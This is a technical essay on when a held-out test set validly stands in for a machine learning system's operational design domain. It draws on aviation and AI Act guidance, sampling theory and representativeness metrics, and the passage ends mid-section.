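# Held-out test sets as a proxy for the operational design domain, and when the proxy is valid

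## What a held-out test set is taken to show, and why trained models are verified with one

Machine learning produces software by fitting a model to examples instead of having a person write the rules. To find out whether the model works, its developers run it on examples they kept out of training, called the held-out test set. The share it gets wrong is the test error. People use the test error to judge how the model will perform well beyond the test set. For example, a car maker that tests a pedestrian detector on a thousand photographs wants to know how well it will work on the streets, in all the weather and light in which the car will drive. Engineers call the written description of those conditions the operational design domain, or ODD.

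The test set therefore acts as a proxy for the domain. How well it does so depends on how the developers gathered it and what they hope to conclude from it. People who work on certifying such systems disagree about both.

### Training, validation and test data

Developers usually divide their labelled examples, which come with the correct answer, into three sets. A learning algorithm fits the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to the training data. The developers then use the validation data to compare versions of the model and choose the settings that the algorithm does not fit, such as the number of layers in a neural network. They set the test data aside until the model is finished. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives much the same definitions in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024 as guidance for companies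 seeking approval for such models in aviation.

The word "validation" has two meanings here. In safety engineering, verification checks that a product meets its requirements, and validation checks that the requirements are right for the intended use. The concept paper uses "validation" in this sense when applicants validate their requirements, but it also calls the data they use to tune the model "validation data". They then verify the trained model on the test set. A model can pass verification with a perfect score and still be dangerous if a requirement is wrong.

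### The domain, and how often each part of it occurs

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of an ODD to the car industry. Aviation had a similar concept, the flight envelope, which is the set of combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft must fly properly. Engineers describe an ODD by listing parameters, such as rain, brightness or altitude, with the range of values each may take. They then assign each component a portion of the whole aircraft's ODD.

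An example from Kaakai and colleagues shows how much defining the domain depends on human choice. A learned component for take-off has a domain from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The designers have too little take-off data from below sea level, so they restrict the learned model to altitudes at or above sea level. But heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so either the designers meant to exclude them or they missed a requirement and will discover it in operation. Kaakai and colleagues also describe a more troublesome case, which they call novelty, where data fall inside every written range but belong outside the domain because the description left out a parameter that matters. Engineers who build a test set from the written ranges alone have no reason to look for such data.

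The operational profile gives the frequency of each condition in actual use, which a list of conditions does not. Writers differ on whether the profile belongs inside the ODD. EASA's definition covers the "range and distribution" of the parameters. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, want an exhaustive list of conditions with their expected proportions, while Kaakai and colleagues add distributions only "when relevant". The arguments are easier to follow if the ODD is treated as the set of conditions and the profile as a separate set of weights on it.

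Two properties of a test set, representativeness and completeness, correspond to these two things. A test set is representative if its cases occur in the same proportions as in the domain. It is complete if it includes every relevant condition, or combination of conditions. EASA defines completeness a little more loosely, as covering the domain "sufficiently", where the applicant's own data requirements determine what is sufficient.

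### A pedestrian detector

Suppose a car has a camera and a model that detects pedestrians. Its operational design domain (ODD) includes day and night, each in dry weather or rain, which gives four combinations, or cells. The developers draw 1,000 images at random from the driving that the ODD describes and check the model's answer on each.

| Cell | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
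| Day, dry | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| Day, rain | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| Night, dry | 120 | 6 | 5% |
| Night, rain | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% |

The detector's overall error rate is 2.5%, but it is 20% on images taken at night in the rain. Those images make up 3% of the total and account for 24% of the errors.

The developers sampled at random, so the mix of images follows the operational profile as closely as chance allows. The set is also complete at this level of detail, because all four cells are present. But anyone who reads only the bottom row will get a false picture of how the car behaves on a wet night. Much of the dispute is about whether this is a defect in the test, a defect in how the result is read, or no defect, given that night rain is rare.

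### Why developers do not check the model directly

A random sample of inputs would be an unusual basis for verifying conventional flight software. Aviation authorities accept a software standard called DO-178C, under which, as Durand and colleagues explain, the developer links each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check those lines, and the results. A reviewer can follow the links from requirement to code and can also find code that serves no requirement.

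A neural network breaks this chain. Its code is short and generic, mostly multiplication and addition, and everything specific to the task is in the parameters. Durand and colleagues give several reasons why nobody can trace a requirement to those parameters. A model may have millions of them, and different subsets act on different inputs. The training algorithm fits them to data, whereas an engineer would have derived them from physics or a requirement. The intermediate layers hold representations that no reviewer can map back to the specification. Code coverage, the usual measure of how thorough the tests are, also loses its meaning, because one input can run every line of a network's code.

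If someone could state exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, a programmer could implement that definition and no one would need a learned model. Kaakai and colleagues write that in machine learning the intended behaviour comes from a body of data, and nobody specifies and programs it. The labelled examples are the closest thing there is to a detailed specification.

Nobody can test every possible input either. A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10^24,082 different forms. Systems with only a few inputs are easier to cover, but they can still have millions of input combinations. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) examines VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots how to climb or descend to avoid another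 aircraft. The paper lists 100, 32, 32 and 60 intervals for the system's four continuous variables. These alone give more than six million combinations, while the database used in the paper holds 1.97 million recorded states.

Mathematics offers two alternatives to testing, but both are limited by the size of modern models. One is formal verification, in which a program proves that the model's output stays within bounds for every input in some region. Durand and colleagues judged in 2023 that these tools were slow and worked only on small networks of a simple type. In 2024, EASA wrote that they appeared to be limited to "local evaluations", meaning checks near particular inputs.

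The other way is a generalisation bound, a theorem that limits how far the error in operation can exceed the error on the training data. EASA asks applicants for such bounds and prints the classic one, which depends on the number of training examples $N$, a measure $d$ of how flexible the family of models is (the VC dimension), and the small probability $\delta$ with which the guarantee may fail:

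$$\text{gap} < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2N/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

With a million training images and a $d$ of one million, which is modest for a neural network, the right-hand side is about 0.83. The theorem then guarantees only that the error in operation exceeds the training error by no more than 83 percentage points, which is too weak to be useful. EASA concedes that for large models the bounds are often too large to use without an unreasonable amount of training data. For now, it suggests using bounds from the testing phase. These bounds do not depend on the model's complexity, but they require a large test set.

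Developers use held-out samples partly because the alternatives do badly, but also because a held-out sample can give an unbiased estimate of how often the model fails. If they finalize the model and then draw test cases at random from some source, the model is as likely to fail on a test case as on the next case from that source. The failure rate on the test cases is then an unbiased estimate of that probability, which means it may be too high or too low in any one draw but is right on average over repeated draws. This doesn't depend on the model's internal structure, so it holds for a network with a billion parameters as well as for a straight line.

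A model cannot be verified on its training data, because training fits the parameters to those data and a model that had memorised its examples would score perfectly. Scores on validation data are also biased, though less so, because the developers picked the version that did best on them. Durand and colleagues compare their approach to hardware qualification, in which engineers treat the hardware as a black box and measure how it performs.

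### From the score to the domain

Developers who conclude from a 2.5% error on their sample that the detector is fit for its ODD are making three inferences, and each needs its own assumption.

They begin with the observed score. Give each case a loss of 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 otherwise, and write $\hat e$ for the average loss over the test cases. The sampling distribution $P$ describes whatever process delivered those cases: these cars, these roads, these months, this rule for picking frames. The expected error $e_P$ is the share of mistakes that the model would make on an endless supply of cases from that process. The step from $\hat e$ to $e_P$ rests on the equation

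$$\mathbb{E}[\hat e] = e_P$$

This use of a test set assumes that its cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that the developers drew each one separately from $P$. It also assumes that the labels are correct and that there was no leakage, meaning that no information about the cases reached the model or its developers beforehand. Leakage biases the score, usually in the model's favour. Dependence among the cases leaves the score right on average but makes it less certain than it would be with the same number of independent cases, since a thousand frames from ten drives contain less information than a thousand frames from a thousand drives.

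The next step goes from $e_P$ to $e_Q$, the expected error when cases come from actual use in the domain. Here the operational profile becomes indispensable, because an ODD without weights has no average error to speak of. With weights, the error in use is a sum over cells, where $q_c$ is the share of use that falls in cell $c$ and $e_c$ is the error rate there:

$$e_Q = \sum_c q_c\, e_c$$

For the pedestrian detector this is 0.70 × 1% + 0.15 × 4% + 0.12 × 5% + 0.03 × 20% = 2.5%, provided that the shares in the sample are also the shares in use. This assumes that $P$ and $Q$ are the same distribution, so the images inside each cell must also resemble what the car will meet there. If all 30 night-rain images came from one well-lit avenue, the 20% would be the wrong figure for night rain in general, even if the number of images were exactly right.

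The passage of time alone can make this assumption less reliable, because test data always come from the past. According to EASA's glossary, data from a different time than the training data are likely to follow a different distribution. The same reasoning applies to data from the years of use after a test.

The last step goes from the average to every part of the domain, and no theorem supports it. Since no cell can contribute more than the whole, all that the average implies about a cell is

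$$e_c \le \frac{e_Q}{q_c}$$

If the average error rate on 1,000 test images is 2.5% and night rain makes up 3% of them, the error rate in night rain could be as high as 83%, because all 25 errors could fall among those 30 images. Estimating the error rate in each part of the domain requires either assuming that errors are spread fairly evenly or measuring each part separately. Each separate measurement is also an average, so the same problem remains within each part. For example, night rain with street lamps may produce very different camera images from night rain without them.

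Calling an error count "acceptable" also assumes that the errors counted are the ones that matter. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a pedestrian detector to show how much work it takes to make sure they are. At the system level, the component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. For the model, this becomes a requirement that the box it draws around a pedestrian be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would hold the whole person. A count of missed pedestrians would not test whether the model meets this requirement.

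The acceptable failure rate also comes from outside the test, from an analysis of what each failure could cause. Durand and colleagues use an illustrative table in which a runway detector may miss the runway once in 10,000 approaches, while an erroneous pitch angle may occur only once in a billion.

Durand and colleagues treat the last two steps almost as one. They expect checks on the data set to ensure that acceptable performance on the test set carries over to the domain, so they want the test set to span the parameter ranges and include rare corner cases, weighted by how likely they are in operation. This weighting is correct for the average, but it means that a rare case on which the model fails badly barely changes the overall score. Including such cases therefore helps ensure acceptable performance across the domain only if somebody examines them one by one.

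Much of the disagreement over test data arises because people worry about different steps in the argument. Some want a random sample from the domain, to secure the first two steps. Others worry about the last step, so they want the test set to cover the domain and are often willing to give up the natural proportions to achieve that. A third group doubts that any test set can support the whole argument, and would rather use the score as one piece of evidence among several.

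### What law and guidance ask of test data

Article 10(3) of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The Act does not define "representative" or "complete".

Under the 2024 text of the Act, the duty starts on 2 August 2026 for the stand-alone uses listed as high-risk, such as recruitment software, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates are not a reliable guide to when the duty will apply.

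Aviation gets its own rules, but they have to fit with the Act, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation through Article 108 (EASA, 2026). On 10 November 2025, EASA published a draft of such rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the section of the Act that contains Article 10. The comment period was three months, and a second notice was to follow in 2026 and carry the general specifications into the rules for each branch of aviation, according to *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a trade-press report by Unmanned Airspace. EASA (2026), a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, still describes the first notice as a proposal.

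The concept paper is also under revision. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no human present. EASA accepted comments on the proposal until 12 August, so Issue 2 remained the reference text through that summer. Issue 2 sets numbered objectives, many with "anticipated means of compliance", which are suggested ways for a company to meet them. Several objectives directly concern test data.

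Objective DA-04 requires the applicant to write down quality requirements for all the data, including completeness, representativeness and the degree of independence between the training, validation and test sets. For less critical uses, EASA would consider relaxing independence, even allowing some overlap between training and test data. For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data point with the other sets. Two neighbouring frames of a video are different data points, so this rule alone would allow one in the training set and the other in the test set. EASA's glossary therefore adds "a certain level of statistical independence" to its definition.

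The means of compliance DM-07-2 describes representativeness as a check that the data have been "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently sampled from the input space". Read literally, this asks for two different kinds of sampling. Uniform sampling over the pedestrian detector's domain would produce as many night-rain images as day-dry ones, while sampling from the right distribution would make only 3% of the images night-rain. The parenthesis suggests that EASA means sampling from the right distribution. For simple parameters such as altitude or time of day, EASA recommends standard statistical tests of fit, but it warns that these may be too shallow for images, where nobody can codify every possible background.

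To assess whether the data are complete, EASA suggests dividing the range of each parameter into intervals, which splits the domain into boxes, and counting the data points in each box.

Near the end of the process, the applicant confirms under two objectives that this work was sufficient. Under DM-08, the applicant confirms, among other things, that the test data cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Under LM-16, the applicant confirms that the evaluation of the model's performance covered all pairs of ODD parameters. With only two parameters, as in the pedestrian example, checking pairs covers every combination. With street lighting as a third parameter, a test set can satisfy the check by including night with rain, night without lamps, and rain without lamps, even if no image combines all three conditions.

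EASA also requires more than the test score. The applicant uses the score in the safety assessment and must separately examine how stable the model is under small disturbances and how it performs in adverse conditions. EASA also notes that if developers correct the data or the training after a poor result, the test set may no longer be valid and they may need a new one.

AMLAS, a process developed by safety engineers at the University of York, produces a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Its six stages run from setting the scope of the argument, through safety requirements, data, learning and verification, to deployment. It groups the data requirements under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Developers do their own testing in the learning stage, and verification is a separate stage after it.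 If the model fails verification, the team may have to revise the model, the data or even the requirements. Hawkins and colleagues want each stage to end in a written argument that states its assumptions and uncertainties, so that a reviewer could at least see and challenge the assumptions behind a test score.

None of these documents specifies how much is enough. Stefani and colleagues observe that how to demonstrate DM-08's "necessary level" of completeness is still undetermined, and that no standard engineering method leads from a written ODD to evidence of having covered it. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports on a two-year research project for EASA in which Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis looked for such methods. The team identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, reviewed over 80 references, and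 tried the most promising techniques on aviation tasks, including drone collision avoidance and aircraft damage detection. Most of the tools had been designed for other purposes, and none isolated even a few of the factors. The team found the methods useful for organising an assessment, but the information they gave remained "fuzzy", and an expert still had to decide whether a data set was complete or representative.

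## The first view: a random sample from the domain is the valid test

Some people hold that a test score is evidence about a domain only if the test cases are a random sample from that domain. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) defend the strictest form of this view in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*. Two of them are machine learning researchers in Austria, and the third works for TÜV AUSTRIA, which inspects and certifies technical products. They complained that the EU's draft AI Act would make companies produce a huge volume of documentation without setting any testable level of quality.

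They argue that fitting millions of parameters to data is so sensitive to small changes in the settings that nobody can predict how the finished model will behave. It may handle three or four inputs correctly and fail on another that lies between them. Engineers who test a bridge under a light load and a heavy one can assume that it will hold under the loads in between, because they know the physics. Testers have no comparable basis for assuming this about a neural network, so they can learn little about other cases from a few well-chosen ones. Nessler and colleagues conclude that testers have to measure the failure rate on random cases, much as medical researchers measure the effect of a drug in a randomised trial.

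They compare a trained model to a knife that its makers optimised on some apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons. In use, it fails on one variety of apple and squashes crooked cucumbers. A buyer would want to know how likely the knife is to fail on a vegetable in a private household in Europe. The same knife would probably have a different failure rate in a commercial kitchen, or in private households in China. A failure rate therefore depends on both the product and the population of uses, and a measured rate has no definite meaning unless the testers specify that population.

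This is why Nessler and colleagues object to the phrase "sufficiently representative", which stayed in the final text of the Act. They call the phrase meaningless unless the test set is a truly random sample from a well-defined distribution, drawn after training has finished. They also reject fixed test sets for certification, because information about such a commercially valuable set could leak into training.

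They allow some departures from plain random sampling. For example, testers may draw more cases from critical regions and adjust the calculation to match, if they can justify this with a precise mathematical argument for the specific application. They also accept that a random test does not measure how well a model withstands attackers, because attackers search for inputs that break the model instead of drawing them from the distribution.

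### A domain that someone can sample from

A tester needs more than an ODD's list of conditions to draw cases at random from the domain. Nessler and colleagues concede that nobody can write a formula for the probability of every possible input, so they ask instead for a description of how someone could, at least in theory, gather one random case at a time. The description should be clear enough that informed outsiders would all understand the same distribution.

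TÜV AUSTRIA built this idea into its certification scheme, which Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, describe. They want each AI system to have a "stochastic application domain definition" with three parts:

- The process that generates the data, and the setting in which the system will operate.
- The technical requirements for the inputs, such as camera settings and resolution.
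- The sampling strategy, which tells a third party how to draw independent cases, given access to the whole domain.

An informed person can use the descriptions of the process and the inputs to decide whether the system applies to a particular case. The sampling strategy then determines the reference distribution that the score applies to.

Small differences in the sampling strategy can matter. For the pedestrian detector, testers might pick a car at random, then a random minute from its year of driving, then one frame from that minute. Or they might pick a car, then one of its journeys, then a frame from that journey. The second procedure gives a five-minute trip as much weight as a five-hour drive. If short trips happen mostly in towns, the two procedures could produce different error rates for the same cars on the same roads.

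Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate the choice with a system that detects scratches in the paint of metal parts. The factory paints 80% of the parts blue and the rest red. Suppose the system classifies every blue part correctly and every red part incorrectly. It will score about 80% on a simple random sample of the factory's output, but 50% on a sample stratified by colour, with equal numbers of red and blue parts. To score 80% on the stratified sample, a system must classify at least 60% of the red parts correctly, even if it makes no mistakes on the blue ones.

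Both samples are random within their own rules, and both scores are correct. A factory needs the simple sample if it wants to know how many of its parts the system will misjudge, and the stratified one if the system must work on both colours. Schweighofer and colleagues add that giving red parts half the weight may be undesirable if they are very rare. A written sampling strategy would also settle the ambiguity in EASA's wording about uniform sampling.

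The company's auditors have found domain definitions that were too loose. Some developers trained and tested a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, although they meant to sell it across Europe. Others simulated certain operating conditions by putting filters over ordinary images, so neither the training nor the test data contained real examples of those conditions. Even a random sample from either data set would not have represented the system's intended domain.

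The definition is a text, so people will also read it slightly differently. Schweighofer and colleagues borrow a solution from product liability law, where courts ask what an average consumer would expect. They treat the true domain as the one that reasonably informed users would collectively understand from the text. An auditor can argue from this standard, but it doesn't settle which of two plausible readings to sample from. People have to use judgement to agree on what they are sampling before the mathematics of random sampling is exact.

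### How much a sample of a given size can prove

Even with a perfect random sample, a model can do well by luck. Suppose that a model must be at least 90% accurate, and that it gets 94 out of 100 test cases right. Schweighofer and colleagues use a binomial test, which asks how often a model with a true accuracy of only 90% would do at least this well:

$$\sum_{k=94}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.9^{k}\,0.1^{100-k}\approx 0.117$$

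Such a model would get 94 or more right almost 12% of the time. This probability is called the p-value, and the usual limit is 5%, so the model fails the test. If it gets 188 out of 200 right, its measured accuracy is still 94%, but the p-value drops to 3.2% and it passes.

The test puts the burden of proof on the developer. A model that fails may well be more than 90% accurate, but the sample may be too small to show it.

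A confidence interval carries similar information in a form that is easier to read. If $\hat e$ is the measured error rate on $n$ cases, Wilson's method gives the interval

$$\frac{\hat e+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat e(1-\hat e)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If testers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The pedestrian detector made 25 errors on 1,000 images, which gives an interval from about 1.7% to 3.7%. A car maker that needs an error rate below 3% can't claim it on this evidence, even though the measured rate is 2.5%. For night rain alone, where a random sample of this size contains only 30 images, the interval runs from about 10% to 37%.

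If a car maker sets a separate requirement for each of the four cells, a model that falls just short in every cell has up to a 5% chance of passing each one by luck. Its chance of passing at least one is then up to $1-0.95^4$, or about 19%. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest dividing the 5% limit by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). This lowers the limit to 1.25% per cell, which takes more images to meet. They warn that the correction can become too strict when there are many requirements.

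Testers can also work out beforehand how many cases they will need. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a standard formula, where $p_0$ is the highest acceptable failure rate and $p$ is the lower rate that the developers expect:

$$n\ \ge\ \left(\frac{a\,s+b\,s_0}{p_0-p}\right)^2,\qquad s=\sqrt{p(1-p)},\quad s_0=\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$$

Here $a$ depends on the risk the testers accept of rejecting a model that is as good as expected, and $b$ on the risk they accept of passing one that only just reaches the limit. Both numbers come from the normal distribution, and each is 1.645 for a risk of 5%. The runway detector of Durand and colleagues is allowed to miss once in 10,000 approaches. If its true miss rate is half that, and both risks are 5%, the test needs about 315,000 independent approaches. Nessler and colleagues accept that such a test can be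 very expensive, and say that this is inevitable for many applications.

### Getting the proportions right

Wiesbrock uses the example of a model that tells cats from dogs to explain why proportions matter. The seller promises that the model will classify 90% of photographs in Germany correctly. From long use, everyone knows that it recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The customer hires two experienced testers, and each picks 1,000 photographs.

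| Who or what picks the photographs | Share of cats | Share of dogs | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first tester | 90% | 10% | 94% |
| The second tester | 10% | 90% | 86% |
| Chance, across Germany | 57% | 43% | 90.7% |

The two testers would give the customer opposite answers about whether the seller has kept the promise, though neither made an error in running the test. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and both testers would have got 90.7% if they had weighted their results for each animal by its real share.

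This problem doesn't arise in the same way for conventional software. When a test fails there, a programmer fixes the bug, and it hardly matters how many test cases of each kind there were. But nobody can repair a neural network in this way, and any such model will always make some mistakes. Wiesbrock therefore argues that a single failure means little and that only the failure rate, which depends on the mix of test cases, can show whether the model is good enough.

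Wiesbrock therefore objects to combinatorial testing, a standard technique for conventional software in which testers choose a small set of cases that includes every pair or triple of conditions at least once. For the cat and dog model, they would choose about as many long-snouted cats as short-snouted ones, regardless of how many of each live in Germany. Wiesbrock writes that unless testers add statistics about the target environment, the results "lack any reference to the intended application domain". He is right if testers treat the pass rate on such a set as the model's accuracy, but his objection is weaker if they only want to find out which combinations cause problems, because they don't need frequencies for that.

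#### Attaching probabilities to an ontology

His own method starts from an ontology, a structured description of the things that can occur in a domain, their properties and how they relate. The ontology divides the domain into classes, like the cells of the pedestrian example. Wiesbrock gives each class a probability. If 3/7 of the animals are dogs and a third of the dogs are black, the class "black dog" gets a probability of 1/7. Testers draw classes at random according to these probabilities and find or simulate a concrete case for each.

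A real domain has too many classes for anyone to specify their probabilities one by one. In his main example, a self-driving train, the properties include track curves, signals, weather and people near the line, and many depend on one another. The modeller therefore specifies only how often each property occurs on its own and describes the dependencies with simple functions, such as one that makes summer warmer than winter. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations. Someone who disagrees with an assumption can find it in the model and change it, which is hard to do with a folder of test images.

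Wiesbrock also says that the modeller should keep dividing the domain into finer classes until all cases within a class are likely to have the same failure rate. For example, night rain with street lamps and night rain without them belong in separate classes if their failure rates differ. He admits that doing this systematically is hardly possible with realistic resources, but claims that any approximation of the population is better than none.

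Some evidence for that claim comes from Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*. In one experiment, they tested an object detector on images from COCO, a large public collection of labelled photographs, selected so that every combination of two, three or four properties appeared. They compared the results with those from random samples of the same size. The more properties they combined, the less the test data resembled the detector's training data. They conclude that combinatorial selection will never reproduce the developer's quality figures. One detector and an ontology that they call rudimentary are limited evidence for "never", although it would be surprising if a nearly uniform selection gave the same average.

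Their other experiment used a network that classifies pedestrians by attributes, for which the developer reported an accuracy of about 0.955. Wiesbrock and Großmann selected test sets in several ways and checked which gave an accuracy close to this figure. Uniform selection gave a clearly different accuracy. Selection by the frequency of each attribute came much closer. It made little difference whether they took the frequencies from the data set or estimated them from web statistics and their own experience. When they also modelled how the attributes depend on one another, the result was closer still.

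The guessed frequencies did almost as well as the real ones, which is encouraging for anyone who has to guess. But Wiesbrock and Großmann took all the test images from the training data and judged each method by whether it agreed with the developer. The experiment therefore shows that rough proportions can recover the average over a known collection of images, but not that the average holds on a street. People's heights and the share of teenagers are also fairly easy to look up, while it is much harder to find out how often a pedestrian steps out from behind a van at dusk.

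#### When the average hides a group

Wiesbrock shows that the night-rain problem can also arise with groups of people. Suppose a train's detector is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million, and it misses one in 10 billion people with light skin but two in 100 million people with dark skin. If both groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million and the detector meets the requirement. Wiesbrock says this is clearly unacceptable and the limit must hold for each group.

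His solution is to restrict the distribution to one group, keep all other proportions within that group the same, and test again. Advocates of random sampling can therefore make claims about parts of a domain as well as its average, but each part needs a random sample large enough to support its own claim.

### Checking a data set that already exists

Companies often have a data set already and want to know whether it is representative. On the strict view, no later check can establish this, because representativeness comes from how the cases were drawn, though a check can still reveal that the proportions are wrong. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) compared several such checks in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), using 1.97 million rows of data from simulated near-collisions between aircraft.

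All their checks take one parameter at a time, such as the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. They divide its range into $k$ bins and decide what share of the data $p_i$ ought to fall in each bin. If $O_i$ is the number of rows that actually fall in bin $i$ and $n$ is the total, the chi-squared statistic is

$$\chi^2=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{(O_i-np_i)^2}{np_i}$$

For data drawn at random from the target distribution, the test statistic averages about $k-1$, where $k$ is the number of bins. With 100 bins, chance produces a value above 123 only 5% of the time, so a higher value is evidence that the data do not match the target. EASA's guidance lists this test as one way to check simple parameters.

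Stefani and colleagues tried the test on the time left until the two aircraft are closest. This time falls at a steady rate, so records taken at regular intervals are spread almost evenly over the range, and the data match a uniform target very closely. But the test still rejected the match, however many bins they used.

The reason is that the statistic grows with the size of the data set. Suppose each of 100 bins should hold 1% of the rows, but half hold 1.02% and the other half 0.98%. This difference would not matter in practice, but it adds $0.0004\,n$ to the statistic, on top of the 99 or so expected from chance. With 10,000 rows it adds 4, and the data will usually pass. With 1.97 million rows it adds 788, and the data will certainly fail.

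The chi-squared test also puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. It starts from the assumption that the data match the target, so a company with a small data set can pass simply because it has too little data to reveal a mismatch. The binomial test starts from the assumption that the model isn't good enough, and the developer needs enough data to refute it.

Stefani and colleagues therefore measure how large the mismatch is, using two other quantities. If $o_i=O_i/n$ is the observed share in bin $i$, these are Cramér's V and the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

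$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}}\qquad\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log\frac{p_i}{o_i}$$

Both measures are zero when the data match the target perfectly, and neither grows just because there are more rows. The divergence is especially sensitive to empty bins that should contain data. One such bin would make it infinite, so Stefani and colleagues give every empty bin a share of one in a million. The result depends on the share they chose. With natural logarithms, an empty bin that should hold 1% of the data adds about 0.09. They rate a divergence below 0.05 as excellent and one of 0.5 or more as a fail. The corresponding limits for Cramér's V are 0.1 and 0.4. They present these limits as engineering guidance because EASA has set none.

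| Parameter | Assumed target | Bins with data | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach (vertical system) | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 |
| Difference in altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.04 |
| Own rate of climb or descent | Normal | 64.35% | 1.55 |
| Bearing of the other aircraft | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.12 |
| Relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.16 |

Counting only filled bins would have made both the altitude and bearing data look adequate. The altitude data fill almost 90% of the bins but still fail badly, because nearly all of the rows lie within 500 feet of zero, while the target spreads them over 2,800 feet in each direction. The bearing data are an even clearer case, with more than 99% of the bins filled and a divergence of 1.12.

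Cramér's V seems to give a different result for altitude. Stefani and colleagues report a value of 0.17, which they rate as good. However, their values appear to come from a different formula. In their discussion, they describe also dividing by the degrees of freedom, which makes V about ten times smaller when there are 100 bins. The formula above would give about 1.67 for altitude, far beyond the limit for a fail, and the two measures would agree.

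Checking parameters one at a time also ignores how they combine, a weakness Stefani and colleagues acknowledge when they leave the joint distribution out of their study. In the pedestrian example, 15% of the images show night and 18% show rain. A test set could match both shares exactly with 67% of its images from dry days, 18% from rainy days, 15% from dry nights and none from rainy nights, the worst cell. If the error rate in each cell stayed the same, the overall error rate would fall from 2.5% to 2.1%.

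### When nobody knows the true frequencies

All of this requires a target distribution. Stefani and colleagues recommend deriving it from real operational data if available, otherwise from simulations, then physical assumptions, and finally expert judgement. They used expert knowledge and engineering assumptions in their own demonstration. They concede that the failing grade for altitude is partly due to the target, since aircraft in realistic encounters tend to be at similar altitudes. When the data and the target differ, the divergence doesn't show which one is wrong.

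This is the weakest point of the view, and software engineers knew about it long before they tested neural networks. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) says the exact operational profile is difficult, if not impossible, to know before a product's release, and shows that the best testing plan for one profile may do quite badly under another.

The best reply is that testers can draw a random sample without knowing the distribution. A pollster can call random voters without knowing how many people support a party. Similarly, a car maker with cameras in its customers' cars could draw frames at random without knowing how often it rains at night, then estimate that frequency from the sample. Nessler and colleagues can give this reply because they ask for a description of a sampling process. It helps Wiesbrock less, because he has to put numbers on his classes.

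But a random sample requires access to the population, and a product's population of uses doesn't exist until the product is on sale. Developers have to sample from another population instead, such as drives by their own test fleet or by people in ordinary cars, and then argue that it is similar enough. Some domains have hardly any suitable substitute. Near-collisions between aircraft, for example, are so rare and dangerous that researchers simulate them, and someone has to decide what mix of encounters to include.

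Records from actual use help once they exist, but they also have gaps. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that such records may contain few examples of important groups of tasks, and that users may give feedback selectively. It cites an evaluation in which the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If four fifths of the questions in use resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, the model will answer about 84% of them correctly. If only one fifth resemble the first, the same model will answer about 62% correctly.

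Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider software that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene, for example by braking. Some logs record only that the software failed, not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They find that even assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. They also describe the assumption that successive decisions are independent draws from a stable profile as "only approximate, at best".

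#### Using a range of frequencies

If nobody knows the frequencies exactly, testers can at least work with a range. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, do this for collections of driving scenarios. They start with a guess $y_c$ at the share of each cell and decide how many observations $n_0$ the guess is worth. If $m_c$ out of $m$ recorded situations fall in cell $c$, their estimate of its share is

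$$\hat q_c=\frac{n_0\,y_c+m_c}{n_0+m}$$

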